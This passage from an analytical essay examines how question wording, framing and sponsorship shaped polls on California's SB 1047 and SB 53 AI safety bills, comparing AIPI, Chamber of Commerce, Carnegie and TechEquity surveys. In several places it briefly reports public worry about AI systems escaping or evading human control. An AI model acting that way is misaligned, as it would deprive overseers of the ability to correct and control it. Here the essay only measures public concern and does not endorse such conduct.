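The same sample answered all the questions, so chance differences between samples can't explain the drop. Repetition might explain part of it. If AIPI asked the questions in the order it reported them, respondents had already read the opponents' case twice before they saw the names. Even so, the critics gained only eight of the 14 points that supporters lost, and the share of respondents who chose neither side rose by the other six.

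The question about risks measures support for the bill even less directly. Respondents said whether they worried more about bad actors misusing AI or about the concentration of power in "Big Tech and closed-source AI models". The 31% who worried more about concentration did not necessarily oppose SB 1047, since someone who distrusts large technology companies might well want the state to regulate them.

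The joint poll appears to contradict the Chamber's on whether the state or federal government should act. In the Chamber's poll, Rosenblatt had found twice as many voters for federal policy as for state policy. One condition in the joint poll's question may explain the difference. Bold Decision asked which level of government was best placed to set policy, while Colson and Ball asked whether California should take the lead "if Congress remains inactive". A voter who preferred a federal law but wanted a state law in the meantime would have counted for opposite sides in the two polls.

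Many voters may not see state and federal regulation as alternatives. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports a national poll in which 73% wanted both levels of government to regulate AI. Common Sense Media is an advocacy group that was fighting a proposed ban on state AI laws.

### What joint authorship could fix

Ball's involvement removed the simplest objection to AIPI's polls, that people who wanted the bill had chosen every word. Even The American Prospect, which attacked the Chamber's question, had called AIPI a "pro-regulation polling shop". Opponents could less easily dismiss a poll that a well-known critic had helped to produce. The results also carry some weight because the critics' side trailed on all five questions and never got above 34%.

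After the veto, Ball urged AI safety advocates not to join unions and other groups in a broad campaign against AI, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He did not argue that the public was with him, and he conceded that, "given public sentiment about AI", such a campaign might be "the path of least resistance".

Ball helped write the questions, but AIPI ran the poll and announced the results, under a headline saying that 2.5 times as many voters supported the bill as opposed it. The headline also called Ball an "anti-bill economist", although the biography beneath it describes a career in policy research. The announcement does not quote him. From the same data, a critic could have written that fewer than half of voters sided with the bill's supporters once they knew who was on each side. Agreeing on a poll's wording does not stop its sponsor from choosing which results to emphasise.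 Astral Codex Ten gave its readers only the figures of 62% and 25%.

Ball also didn't speak for the bill's other critics. He worried about open-source developers and unclear legal duties, while the Chamber worried about business leaving California. Ball was a friendly critic who called the AI safety movement a long-term friend of people who want technological progress. The bill's more hostile opponents had no reason to feel bound by the wording he helped write.

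Careful writing by two authors could not change who answered the poll. AIPI, like YouGov in Economic Security Project Action's *RV Omni 2024 September A* (2024), relied on people who had joined a web panel, which may have introduced bias that the margin of error does not account for. Interviewing only in English also left out voters who would have needed another language.

A better sample was feasible. Only days earlier, the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), a nonpartisan research organisation, had finished a survey that included 1,071 likely voters, who could answer in English or Spanish. The survey, *Californians and Their Government* (2024), used a panel that the research company Ipsos recruits from randomly chosen addresses. The survey's margin of error was 3.7 points, about the same as AIPI's.

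### What a better joint poll would add

The most useful addition would have been a group that saw no arguments. Colson and Ball could have randomly assigned respondents to read only the description of the bill, the description with both sides' arguments, or the arguments with the names attached, then asked everyone whether they supported or opposed SB 1047. Comparing the groups' answers would have measured the effect of the arguments and the names.

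AIPI's sample was just about large enough for this. Each group would have had about 340 people and a margin of error of about six points, so the margin on the difference between two groups would have been about 8.6 points. A fall from 62% to 48% would have been well outside that margin, but a fall from 62% to 54% could have been chance. Detecting a five-point difference would require each group to be as large as AIPI's entire sample.

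Each side should also write its own best case, with more than one critic writing for the opponents. The Chamber could have written the argument about jobs and Ball the one about open-source AI, with each shown to different respondents. Half the sample should read the supporters' case first and half the opponents', because in AIPI's published wording the supporters' warning comes immediately before the request for an opinion.

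The supporter and critic could also agree before the interviews which result to lead with, and issue a joint statement. They could hand the fieldwork to a university so that neither side controlled it. For the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 survey of 1,601 Californians, its researchers designed the questions themselves after holding workshops to collect suggestions from advisers in government, universities, industry and civil society. That approach avoids bargaining between two campaigners but requires both to trust the researchers.

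None of these changes would show whether voters cared about the bill before a pollster described it. A joint poll would need a question at the outset on whether people had heard of SB 1047, and a later one on how strongly they felt about it. AIPI's announcement reports neither. A more ambitious option is a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin first described in 1988. Organisers poll a random sample, give its members balanced briefing material and time to question experts from both sides, and then poll them again. This suits a technical bill, but it measures what voters would think after studying the subject, which may differ considerably from what they think now.

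Finally, a joint poll could offer voters more choices than yes or no on the whole bill. After the veto, Ball suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements. He told Rozenshtein and colleagues that publishing safety plans was "a good idea in general for the industry". If he and Colson had asked voters to choose between SB 1047, a transparency-only law and no new law, they would have learned how many of the 62% wanted this particular bill and how many just wanted the state to do something.

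## How much of the gap comes from wording and sponsorship

Pollsters told Californians very different things about SB 1047 before asking what they thought of it. The last row of the table below comes from USC's *State poll* (2024), which reports a survey by the University of Southern California and two California State University campuses, none of which had a stake in the bill. A dash marks details missing from the pollster's announcement.

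| Poll in 2024, and who paid if not the pollster | What the bill would do | Arguments for | Arguments against | "Not sure" offered | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May (Center for AI Safety Action Fund) | Make companies test powerful AI and add safeguards against catastrophe | None beyond the description | None | – | 77% | – |
| AIPI, July | Require safety tests and create liability for catastrophic harm | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Lost innovation, red tape, departing companies, harm to small developers | Yes | 59% | 20% |
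| AIPI, early August | – | – | – | Yes | 65% | 25% |
| Bold Decision, August (California Chamber of Commerce) | Create an agency to decide how AI is developed, and fine startups | None | Departing companies, lost jobs | No, but "neutral" | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI, late August | As in July | – | – | Yes | 70% | – |
| YouGov, September, national (Economic Security Project Action) | Almost the same as in May | None beyond the description | None | Yes | 78% | 12% |
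| AIPI and Ball, September | Require safety protocols and audits, create a state board, allow lawsuits | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Concentration of power, harm to open-source AI | Yes | 62% | 25% |
| USC and partners, September | – | – | – | – | 57% | 15% |

Support was highest when the question described the dangers of AI but not the bill's costs, and lowest when it did the reverse.

### What chance, timing and sampling can explain

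Bold Decision's margin of error was 3.09 points and the joint poll's was 3.5. The margin for the difference between them is therefore

√(3.09² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.7 points

The actual difference between 28% and 62% is 34 points, about seven times as large, so chance can't explain it.

AIPI's rise from 59% in July to 65% in early August is another matter. Those polls had margins of 5.2 and 4.9 points, which gives

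√(5.2² + 4.9²) ≈ 7.1 points

A six-point rise falls inside that range. Even if public opinion had not changed, two polls would differ by six points or more about one time in ten, so the rise is not good evidence that support was growing.

One result did change between the same two polls by more than chance would normally produce. The share of respondents who agreed most with the supporters' arguments rose from 57% in July, according to the questionnaire that the Future of Life Institute published, to 70% in early August, according to AIPI. The opponents' share stayed at 16%, so the whole increase was matched by a drop in "not sure" answers. This fits the suspicion that something about the panel or the answer options had changed between the two polls.

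The Chamber's poll and the joint one were a month apart, and Wiener amended the bill between them, so opinion could have shifted. AIPI's early August poll is a better comparison, because it ended on 5 August and the Chamber's began on 9 August, with the same text of the bill before the Legislature. Those two polls differ by 37 points, against a combined margin of error of 5.8. For a shift in opinion to explain that gap, support would have had to collapse within four days and then recover by September.

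The answer options also explain very little of the gap. Bold Decision offered "neutral" where AIPI offered "not sure", and both options attracted people without a firm view. Among respondents who took a side, support was 38% in the Chamber's poll and 71% in the joint poll, still a gap of 33 points.

Recruitment is harder to rule out, since each pollster found respondents in its own way. Still, David Binder Research used the voter file and YouGov used a web panel, and they got 77% and 78% on nearly identical questions. This suggests that recruitment mattered little, but it is not conclusive, because one poll covered California and the other the whole country, and the effects of recruitment and geography could have canceled out. AIPI also says that in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions in the same words, and that the results "tracked closely", though it gives no figures. Nothing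 here suggests that the choice of panel could move support by 30 points, so most of the gap must come from what respondents read.

### Opinions about a law that doesn't exist

In a survey around Cincinnati, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people whether they agreed that the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. No such act existed, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion, according to *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980). Far fewer did when interviewers first asked whether they had one.

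The Washington Post repeated the question in 1995, on the twentieth anniversary of the imaginary law, and 43% of Americans took a position. The newspaper also told some respondents that President Clinton wanted to repeal the act and others that Republicans in Congress did. With that information, more people took a position, and they tended to side with their own party. Something similar may have happened in the joint poll, where Democrats' support for SB 1047 fell after they read that Nancy Pelosi opposed it.

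Answers of this kind are called *non-attitudes*, because the person had no opinion until a pollster asked for one. We don't know how many of the answers on SB 1047 were non-attitudes, because no pollster published a question about whether people had heard of the bill. The closest was a question in Rosenblatt's poll, where 87% of likely voters said they had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about artificial intelligence, but a person can hear a lot about ChatGPT without hearing about a bill in Sacramento.

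Bishop's respondents had only the name of the Public Affairs Act to go on, while voters polled about SB 1047 in 2024 read a description of the bill. Someone who learns for the first time that a law would make companies test whether their AI could help build biological weapons can react sincerely to that idea. Their answer is evidence of what they think of the idea, but much weaker evidence of what they think of the bill, which contained many other provisions.

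When a poll leaves out a "don't know" option, more people without an opinion appear to have one. In many experiments, collected in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked randomly chosen parts of a sample the same question with or without an explicit "don't know" option. Offering it typically led another fifth or so of respondents to choose it, but the split between the two sides among everyone else usually changed little.

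AIPI's July poll shows the effect by accident. After 22% said they were not sure whether they supported SB 1047, AIPI asked whether the bill was too aggressive in regulating AI, just right or not aggressive enough. The results the Future of Life Institute published show no "not sure" option for this question. 60% chose "just right", 25% "not aggressive enough" and 14% "too aggressive", so about a fifth of the sample judged how aggressive the bill was after being unable to say whether they supported it. AIPI could truthfully have announced that 85% of Californians thought the bill was just right or not aggressive enough, even though 59% had said they supported it.

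There is also a case against offering "don't know" as an answer. Jon Krosnick and colleagues analysed nine experiments in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002) and found that the option did not make the remaining answers more reliable. Some people seem to choose it to avoid the effort of thinking. The 34% who were not sure whether Newsom should sign SB 1047 probably included some who leaned one way and would have said so if pressed. Even so, a governor weighing the politics of a veto would want to know that a third of voters did not take a side when they could say they were not sure.

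### Agreement, arguments and order

People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. Schuman and Presser found that about 60% of respondents agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while 57% of a separate group agreed with the reverse. In a Pew Research Center experiment described in its guide *Writing Survey Questions*, 55% of Americans agreed that military strength was the best way to ensure peace, but only 33% chose it when the alternative was diplomacy.

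The main questions about SB 1047 avoided this problem by asking whether people supported or opposed the bill. They were much more vulnerable to *framing*, the effect of stressing one consideration over another. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked Americans whether they favoured letting a hate group hold a political rally. When the question began "given the importance of free speech", 85% were in favour, compared with 45% when it began "given the risk of violence".

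A single clause thus produced a 40-point gap, larger than the gap between the Chamber's poll and the joint one. The Chamber used three paragraphs, and its result is about what one would expect from the research on one-sided questions, even though it differs sharply from the other SB 1047 polls.

Sniderman and Theriault also noted that in real politics people usually hear both sides. When a question included competing considerations, respondents' answers followed their own general principles more closely. This is the best case for two-sided questions like AIPI's, but it depends on the two arguments being similarly strong. Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested the effect of argument strength in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), with experiments on a plan to manage urban growth and on an extremist group's rally. They varied how strong the arguments were, how often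 people saw them and whether the other side replied. Strength mattered more than repetition. Strong arguments on opposite sides tended to offset each other, while a weak argument did little to reduce the effect of a strong one.

A poll can give each side a sentence and still be unbalanced if one side's argument is stronger. Chong and Druckman had other people rate the strength of their arguments before using them, and no SB 1047 pollster is known to have done this. In the joint poll, the argument about open source may have been weaker than the one about biological weapons.

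The order of questions can matter as much as their wording. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit reporters from Communist countries and let them send back the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 36% said yes, compared with 73% when it followed a question about whether Communist countries should admit American reporters. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and got 55% and 75%.

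Bold Decision asked about SB 1047 right after telling voters that AI could bring California millions of jobs. That must have made a threat to jobs more vivid, but nobody can say by how much, because every respondent saw the questions in the same order. The effect was probably smaller than in the case of the reporters. People who had demanded access for American reporters would have looked unfair if they refused it to others, whereas voters could want AI jobs and still support a safety law without seeming unfair.

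### What the sponsor's involvement adds

We can measure the sponsor effect in election polls by comparing them with the result. The polling website FiveThirtyEight used to warn readers that polls released by a party or campaign tended to be about four or five points too favourable to their own side. The public never votes on most bills, so there is no comparable check on issue polls. For SB 1047, the closest available check is a comparison with USC's survey of 1,685 likely voters.

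USC's poll found 57% in favour, two points below AIPI's July result. David Binder Research's poll for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund found support 20 points higher than USC's, and the Chamber's poll found it 29 points lower. If having a stake in the bill biased every poll by a similar amount, AIPI's result would be much further from USC's. The Action Fund and the Chamber got such different results because the questions they paid for left out the other side's arguments entirely.

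Among people who took a side, support for SB 1047 was slightly lower in AIPI's polls (75% in July and 71% in the joint poll) than in USC's survey (79%). USC's announcement does not give the question, so this should not be taken as a sign that AIPI went out of its way to avoid favouring the bill. If USC used a short, neutral description with no arguments, that would have left more people undecided and given fewer of them a reason to object.

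The joint poll is also a rough test of AIPI's wording. Its result of 62% was halfway between the 59% and 65% that AIPI had found alone, so Ball's involvement did not noticeably reduce support.

### How the alternative on offer changes the answer

AIPI returned to question wording in June 2026 with a national survey of 1,007 likely voters. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight differently framed questions, and concluded that a majority supports oversight however the question is worded.

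At least 59% of respondents favored oversight under every framing, so it is fair to conclude that most favored it. But the 19-point range can't be attributed to wording alone, because the eight questions covered different policies. The full questionnaire, AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), shows that 59% supported having government experts test AI models before release, while 78% supported making companies build in safety measures when the only alternative was no regulation.

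The 78% question was also less balanced than AIPI suggested. The institute said that most of its policy questions paired each option "against its strongest objection". But in this one, the guardrails option was described as preventing biological weapons and stopping AI from evading human control, while the no-regulation option listed no benefits, such as faster innovation, and placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. The 59% question, by contrast, included critics' warnings about government influence over private companies and slower American development.

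Two questions in the survey allow a closer comparison, because voters read a similar argument against each, that it would mean too much government control and slower progress. A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before releasing the most powerful systems had 71% support, 12 points more than testing by government experts. Part of the difference may come from who does the testing, since SB 1047's proposed state body was also its least popular part in AIPI's July 2024 poll.

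AIPI says it used *split samples* for several of these subjects, giving different wordings to different randomly chosen respondents. Its questionnaire lists smaller numbers of respondents for two questions that only some people saw, on past vote and party leaning, but not for any policy question. If everybody answered all eight, earlier questions could have affected later ones.

The survey's highest figures are its least informative. AIPI put "86% want a guaranteed off switch" near the top of its report, but that result comes from an agree-or-disagree question that included no opposing argument. Two similar questions had 84% and 82% agreement. The one with 84% combined two claims, that there was "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should ensure it was addressed, so anyone who accepted the risk but distrusted Congress had no accurate answer. When AIPI asked about a single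 policy and included arguments from both sides, support ranged from 55% to 71%.

The survey is most useful where AIPI kept a proposal the same and changed only what it was up against.

| Proposal | Alternative offered | Chose the proposal | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new data centers in your community | Allow them, with no rules specific to AI | 57% | 21% | 22% |
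| No new data centers in your community | Allow them, with guardrails on AI | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | Guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Support for banning local data centers fell by 19 points when the poll offered a different alternative. The drop was similar among Democrats (63% to 44%), Republicans (49% to 29%) and independents (59% to 41%). The second alternative included help for displaced workers as well as safety rules, so the drop does not measure voters' concern about safety in particular.

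Support for the temporary ban on more powerful AI dropped much more, by 42 points. A voter who prefers guardrails to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, would choose the ban when the alternative is no regulation and reject it when the alternative is guardrails, without changing her mind. She could therefore appear as a supporter of banning advanced AI in one press release and as an opponent in another.

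Polls usually ask about a policy without naming an alternative, which leaves people to imagine one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports a June and July survey of 1,320 adult citizens in which 61% opposed a data center near their home. This is close to the 57% in AIPI's survey who preferred banning data centers to allowing them without AI rules. Perhaps most people asked about a data center picture one without special rules.

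Respondents asked about SB 1047 would most naturally have compared it with California doing nothing. If pollsters had offered a milder law as the alternative, support for the bill might have dropped, as it did for the ban in June 2026.

AIPI's headings sometimes overstate its results. One says that every oversight measure "tested" cleared 65% among Republicans, but in the questionnaire, 62% of Republicans preferred required review to voluntary review, and 61% preferred government-led standards to company-led ones.

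### An industry-side attack on a poll

Groups on industry's side have also challenged the wording of polls about AI. In March 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that takes funding from technology companies, published *Polling as Propaganda*. It criticized *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide presentation by the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research. ITIF called the survey a "campaign tool wearing a white lab coat".

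ITIF's best example of loaded wording is a question about what the government should put first in managing AI. One option was to help workers who lost their jobs to AI, even if that limited tech companies' profits. The other was to give those companies incentives, even if they profited "while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents chose the first, 58% to 20%. ITIF is right that the question is loaded, because the first option hurts tech companies while the second hurts workers. But ITIF made it look more lopsided than it was by cutting the second option's main attraction from the middle of the quotation, "so that America outcompetes the rest of the world in developing AI".

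ITIF also accused Blue Rose, wrongly or at least without evidence, of *priming* respondents (putting them in a certain frame of mind before asking for their views) with talk of an economy "rigged for the elite". It then dismissed the finding that 64% agreed as circular. In the presentation, the language about stacking the deck appears in a summary written for readers. The 64% comes from a two-sided question, in which 26% chose the opposite view, that things in America are mostly fair. Blue Rose asked that question in December 2025, in a different survey from the AI questions, so it can't have influenced the answers about AI.

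ITIF's charge of selective reporting is also weak. ITIF said Blue Rose buried a finding that Americans were almost evenly split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic, while leading with the 69% who thought an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Both findings appear on the tenth slide, under a heading that begins "Americans aren't wholly anti-AI", and neither is in the opening summary.

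The same slide has a second question, which ITIF did not mention, about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole. On that question, 18% were optimistic, 39% pessimistic and 29% not sure. Compared with the question ITIF preferred, optimism was 26 points lower, while pessimism was almost the same. The change of subject may explain some of the difference, since people can expect AI to develop well and still worry about society. But many of the optimists in the first question seem to have had no firm view and chosen "not sure" when they could. If so, excluding unsure respondents does not always preserve the balance of opinion, although it usually did in Schuman and Presser's experiments.

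Two of ITIF's complaints are valid. Blue Rose claimed that voters saw the cost of living and the rise of AI as "one unified threat", but the presentation includes no question about whether people connect the two. The last slide, which is about which videos increase support for Democrats, contains an ad script that begins with the claim that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. Blue Rose gives no source for that forecast.

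The last slide is therefore a message test. It is better designed than the Chamber's because Blue Rose used experiments with more than a thousand videos to estimate how much each one persuaded people. But the purpose of the ad tests doesn't discredit the firm's other questions, which have to be judged individually.

### What holds up under fair wording

A fair question about SB 1047 would at least have stated the bill's purpose and given a real argument from each side. AIPI's July question and the joint poll's main question both did, whatever their other faults. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 39 points in the AIPI poll and 37 in the joint poll. The lead was 40 points in AIPI's early August poll and 42 in USC's survey.

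The lead was steadier than the level of support, which ranged from 57% to 65% in the same four polls. Support varied largely because the share of people without an opinion did. Californians who learned the bill's basic purpose appear to have favoured it by a wide margin. The claim that three-quarters or more of them supported SB 1047 depends on a question that included no opposing argument.

Strength of feeling does not hold up nearly as well. In the polls that described only benefits, 55% of all respondents (David Binder Research) and 54% (Economic Security Project Action's national poll) strongly supported the bill. In the Chamber's poll, 11% strongly supported it and 21% strongly opposed it. Strongly held views should have withstood three hostile paragraphs better than that. When AIPI asked in July whether a legislator's support for SB 1047 would affect respondents' votes, 47% said it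 would make no difference, although they had just answered a dozen questions about the bill.

The polls contradict each other most plainly on whether the state or the federal government should regulate AI.

| Poll in 2024 | Choice offered | For state action | Other option | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | California should lead on regulating AI, or should avoid harsh regulations | 57% | 16% | 27% |
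| Bold Decision, August | Policy is best addressed at the state level, or at the federal level | 25% | 51% | 24% |
| AIPI and Ball, September | California should lead if Congress remains inactive, or only the federal government should regulate | 47% | 34% | 19% |

AIPI's July question did not mention the federal government. It contrasted leadership with harshness, which sounds less attractive, and came at the end of a long series of questions about SB 1047. Bold Decision asked its question immediately after the one about startups and state bureaucrats, which had just given respondents reasons to distrust Sacramento. The joint poll included the argument that the federal option would avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws.

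None of the three let people choose both levels of government, as most voters did in Common Sense Media's later poll. The first two also didn't let people say that states should regulate only for the time being. AIPI's June 2026 survey did, and half of voters nationwide agreed that states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes a law. Another 20% wanted states to set their own rules without that limit, 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, and 14% were unsure. Since 70% would let states act now and 66% would not let them do so indefinitely, the Chamber and AIPI could each have drawn a truthful headline from the same answers.

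## Polling around SB 53, and surveys by bodies with no stake in the bills

Neither side seems to have published a poll that named SB 53, though a campaign may have an unpublished one. No run of rival polls like the previous year's came out while the Legislature was debating the bill. The evidence of what Californians thought of it is therefore limited to surveys about AI in general and a poll of one congressional district taken eight months after Newsom signed it.

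### Why a narrower bill drew less polling

Pollsters had less material for questions about SB 53. Transformer reported in September 2025 that the bill's critics complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, mostly in Wiener's office rather than in opinion pieces. The Chamber's 2024 argument about startups and enormous fines would have been hard to reuse because lawmakers had just raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million a year. They had also dropped a requirement for outside audits from 2030. The industry was also divided. Anthropic became the first large AI company to back the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

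Supporters probably had less use for a poll too. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 despite several polls showing majority support for it, so another was unlikely to persuade him. SB 53 also followed the recommendations of an expert group he had set up.

GovTech reported that some of the industry's largest names put millions into a last-ditch campaign against the bill. Transformer described two new political spending groups formed to discourage AI regulation. One belongs to Meta, and the other is backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Groups with budgets like that often pay for private polls, so opponents may well have polled voters on SB 53 without publishing the results.

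Dean Ball gave another reason to doubt that the bill had much public appeal. He told Transformer that the average American would not trust AI companies more because of "mandatory disclosures about how they mitigate biorisk", although he added that the bill might still be worth passing. But polls can show high support for a policy even when few people think about the subject. In April 2026, 84% of Californians backed making AI companies disclose the data that trains their systems, according to DHM Research's *Californians Are Using AI at Work, But Still Doubt Its Payoff*. SB 53's supporters could probably have obtained a similar polling figure at any time.

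### What the two camps published instead

On 25 August 2025, less than three weeks before the Legislature's final votes on SB 53, the Chamber launched an advertising campaign called "Keep California Leading the AI Race". In its announcement, it urged officials to avoid "uneven, only-in-California regulations" and warned that too many hurdles could lead companies to expand elsewhere (CalChamber, 2025). It did not name SB 53 or cite a poll. Its evidence was that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and that AI entrepreneurs had raised $74.6 billion in venture capital in six months.

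The Chamber continued its annual voter surveys, conducted by Bold Decision, with editions dated November 2024 and October 2025. The first came before Wiener introduced SB 53 and the second after Newsom had signed it, so neither could have been used in the fight over the bill.

Among groups that wanted more regulation, TechEquity, which campaigns on technology and economic inequality, published the most substantial survey of Californians that summer. For *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025), Lake Research Partners and two other firms surveyed 1,400 adults from an online panel between 29 April and 8 May. The report also covers two focus groups with 21 people in July.

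The best-known figure in TechEquity's report is that 70% of respondents want the government to set up safeguards against the "most common harms" of AI. The report also says that 70% think California needs strong laws to make AI fair and that voluntary rules don't go far enough. *People in California Want Strong Laws Governing AI*, published by the MacArthur Foundation, a funder of the study, repeats the version about fairness. TechEquity's report doesn't include the survey question, so readers can't tell which version is closer to what respondents were asked.

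Neither version describes SB 53, which deals with rare disasters and doesn't address fairness. TechEquity was concerned with a different dispute, and its introduction was critical of the California Privacy Protection Agency, which had just approved weakened rules on automated decisions. The group did directly contradict the Chamber on one point, concluding that Californians don't want lawmakers to put winning the AI race ahead of making the technology trustworthy. It gives no figure from the new survey to support this, and it cites AIPI's 2023 poll for a similar claim in the introduction.

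### Carnegie's questions

*Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) is the best independent evidence. YouGov interviewed 1,601 adults in English and Spanish between 27 June and 24 July 2025, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. At the time, Newsom's expert group had just published its final report, and SB 53 was halfway through the Legislature. Carnegie published the results on 9 October, ten days after Newsom signed the bill.

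Carnegie takes no positions on policy, and its researchers had the final word on the questions. However, Carnegie scholars had contributed to the expert group's report, and TechEquity's chief advocacy officer was one of the survey's 18 advisers. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the work. These ties are much weaker than those between a bill sponsor and a poll it commissions.

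The survey question closest to either bill was whether the government should make AI companies "test their most advanced systems for safety" and set out in detail how they would prevent harm. Of all respondents, 77% agreed, including 57% who agreed strongly. A May 2024 David Binder Research poll, paid for by a sponsor of SB 1047, had found 77% in favour of that bill, including 55% strongly in favour.

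The exact match is partly luck, since the questions were different. But both questions described a benefit without mentioning a drawback or an opposing argument, and equally one-sided questions can produce results as favorable for a neutral pollster as for a campaign. Carnegie's question was also a statement to agree with, the format that drew contradictory answers in Schuman and Presser's experiments on crime.

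Carnegie's question doesn't distinguish between the two bills either. SB 1047 would have required both tests and a plan, while SB 53 lets companies set their own safety standards. Someone who agreed with Carnegie's statement might have thought SB 53 a sensible first step or far too weak. The question also didn't specify whether "the government" meant the state or federal government.

Klaus and colleagues asked about two other ideas that appear in SB 53. One was protection for technology workers who report illegal uses of AI, which 79% supported and 8% opposed. Support was nearly the same among Democrats (86%) and Republicans (84%). It was higher among registered voters (83%) than among other adults (60%), so the statewide figure slightly understates support in the electorate. SB 53's protections are narrower than the policy in the question because they cover reports about catastrophic risks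 and violations of SB 53 itself.

The other idea, a public computing cluster for AI research, did much worse. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 included a version of it, called CalCompute. Only 45% of Californians supported the state creating one, even though the survey described its goal as AI that was "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable for all". Most Democrats (56%) supported it, but more Republicans opposed it than supported it. When Newsom signed SB 53, Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, had put CalCompute first in its description of the law.

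AIPI's earlier results on SB 1047's proposed state division and on testing by government experts fit the same pattern. Californians may prefer rules for AI companies to new government programs. Three questions with different wording are weak evidence for that preference, but a poll that describes only companies' duties would not detect it.

Some of Carnegie's results also support the Chamber's case. Carnegie found that 66% of Californians thought AI was important to the state's economic growth and competitiveness, while 53% strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation. Those shares add up to 119%, so at least 19% must have held both views, and probably many more did. In 2024 the Chamber had asked about the economy, the bill's supporters had asked about safety, and each had found a majority.

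### Which dangers worried people

Most pollsters who described the case for SB 1047 mentioned biological weapons. But when Carnegie let Californians pick their greatest worries from a long list, weapons ranked near the bottom.

| Risk from AI | Share citing it as a major concern |
|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 72% |
| Spam and fraud | 65% |
| Misinformation and manipulation | 64% |
| Cybersecurity harms | 61% |
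| Loss of human control of AI | 56% |
| Job loss from automation | 49% |
| Chemical, biological or radiological weapons | 38% |
| Climate and environmental effects | 35% |

TechEquity found much the same order of concern. In its survey, 64% of respondents were worried about deepfakes and 59% about disinformation, compared with 40% about AI manipulating financial markets and 34% about AI taking control of nuclear weapons.

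This is a reason to doubt that the SB 1047 polls uncovered an existing fear of AI-built weapons. Voters reacted to a danger that the pollster had just described, and many would not have named it themselves. Klaus and colleagues cautiously suggested that people might have considered the risk and judged it less pressing, or might not have known much about it.

Although the figure for weapons was low, majorities of Californians worried about cyberattacks and about models escaping human control, which Wiener also wanted to prevent. Some of the 61% who chose cybersecurity were presumably thinking of stolen passwords rather than attacks on power grids, but loss of control is a catastrophic risk by most accounts, and more people cited it than cited job losses.

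TechEquity also looked at whether support for regulation depended on knowing little about AI. Respondents rated their familiarity with AI's concepts, risks and underlying technologies, and the firms combined the ratings into a score. People with high scores were less worried about the risks but felt more strongly that the government should regulate AI. This counts against the view that support comes mainly from frightened people who know nothing about AI. A test of knowledge would be stronger evidence, since people who say they understand AI may be wrong.

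### Wanting rules without trusting anyone to write them

Most of the people who wanted the government to act did not trust it to do the job well. TechEquity's poll found that 35% of respondents trusted the state government to control AI and 59% did not, while 32% trusted the federal government and 64% did not.

AI companies did no better. Carnegie found that 59% did not trust them to build and use AI in ways that protected people's personal data. Even so, 72% agreed that organisations investing in AI should help to establish guidelines for its safe use, and 67% wanted a nationwide effort involving industry, government, universities and civil society. Some of this support may come from people's habit of agreeing with survey statements. But it is also reasonable to want a company's engineers to be consulted without letting the company decide.

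Participants in TechEquity's focus groups blamed lobbying for their distrust of government. One feared that large corporations would "control whatever commission we set up". This participant wanted tougher regulation, but the fear is also a reason for caution about SB 1047's proposed board. No pollster in 2024 offered it as a reason to oppose the bill.

SB 53 got rid of the board, but it still depends on companies to write their own safety frameworks and on the Attorney General to enforce the law. No survey measured whether Californians who trusted neither preferred SB 53 to SB 1047, thought it worse, or saw little difference.

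Politicians in Sacramento could easily have misread public opinion. In the summer of 2025, Politico and two Berkeley research centres, the Citrin Center and the Possibility Lab, surveyed 1,445 registered voters and roughly 500 subscribers to Politico's policy news service. *Poll shows California policy influencers want harsher social media laws than voters* (2025) reports that the subscribers were keener than the voters on restricting social media; 75% of subscribers wanted posts fact-checked and 67% wanted students kept off social media at school. Daily Caller News Foundation's *California Voters Are Straying From Their Dem Leaders, Poll Finds* lists AI, immigration and vehicle emissions among the subjects on which the two groups were far apart. The social media results reverse the usual account of SB 1047, in which voters wanted a law and insiders stopped it.

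California's best-known independent pollsters, PPIC and the Berkeley IGS Poll, do not seem to have asked about SB 53. CapRadio reported an earlier PPIC finding that just over half of Californians viewed AI negatively, although two-thirds were not concerned that it would lead their own employers to cut jobs or hours. Emerson polled the state in February 2026, and the AI results in The Dallas Express' *AI Job Losses Loom Large for 63% of Voters* were about employment and data centers. Pollsters who chose their own questions usually asked about subjects closer to people's daily lives than the safety plans of a few large developers.

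### After SB 53 became law

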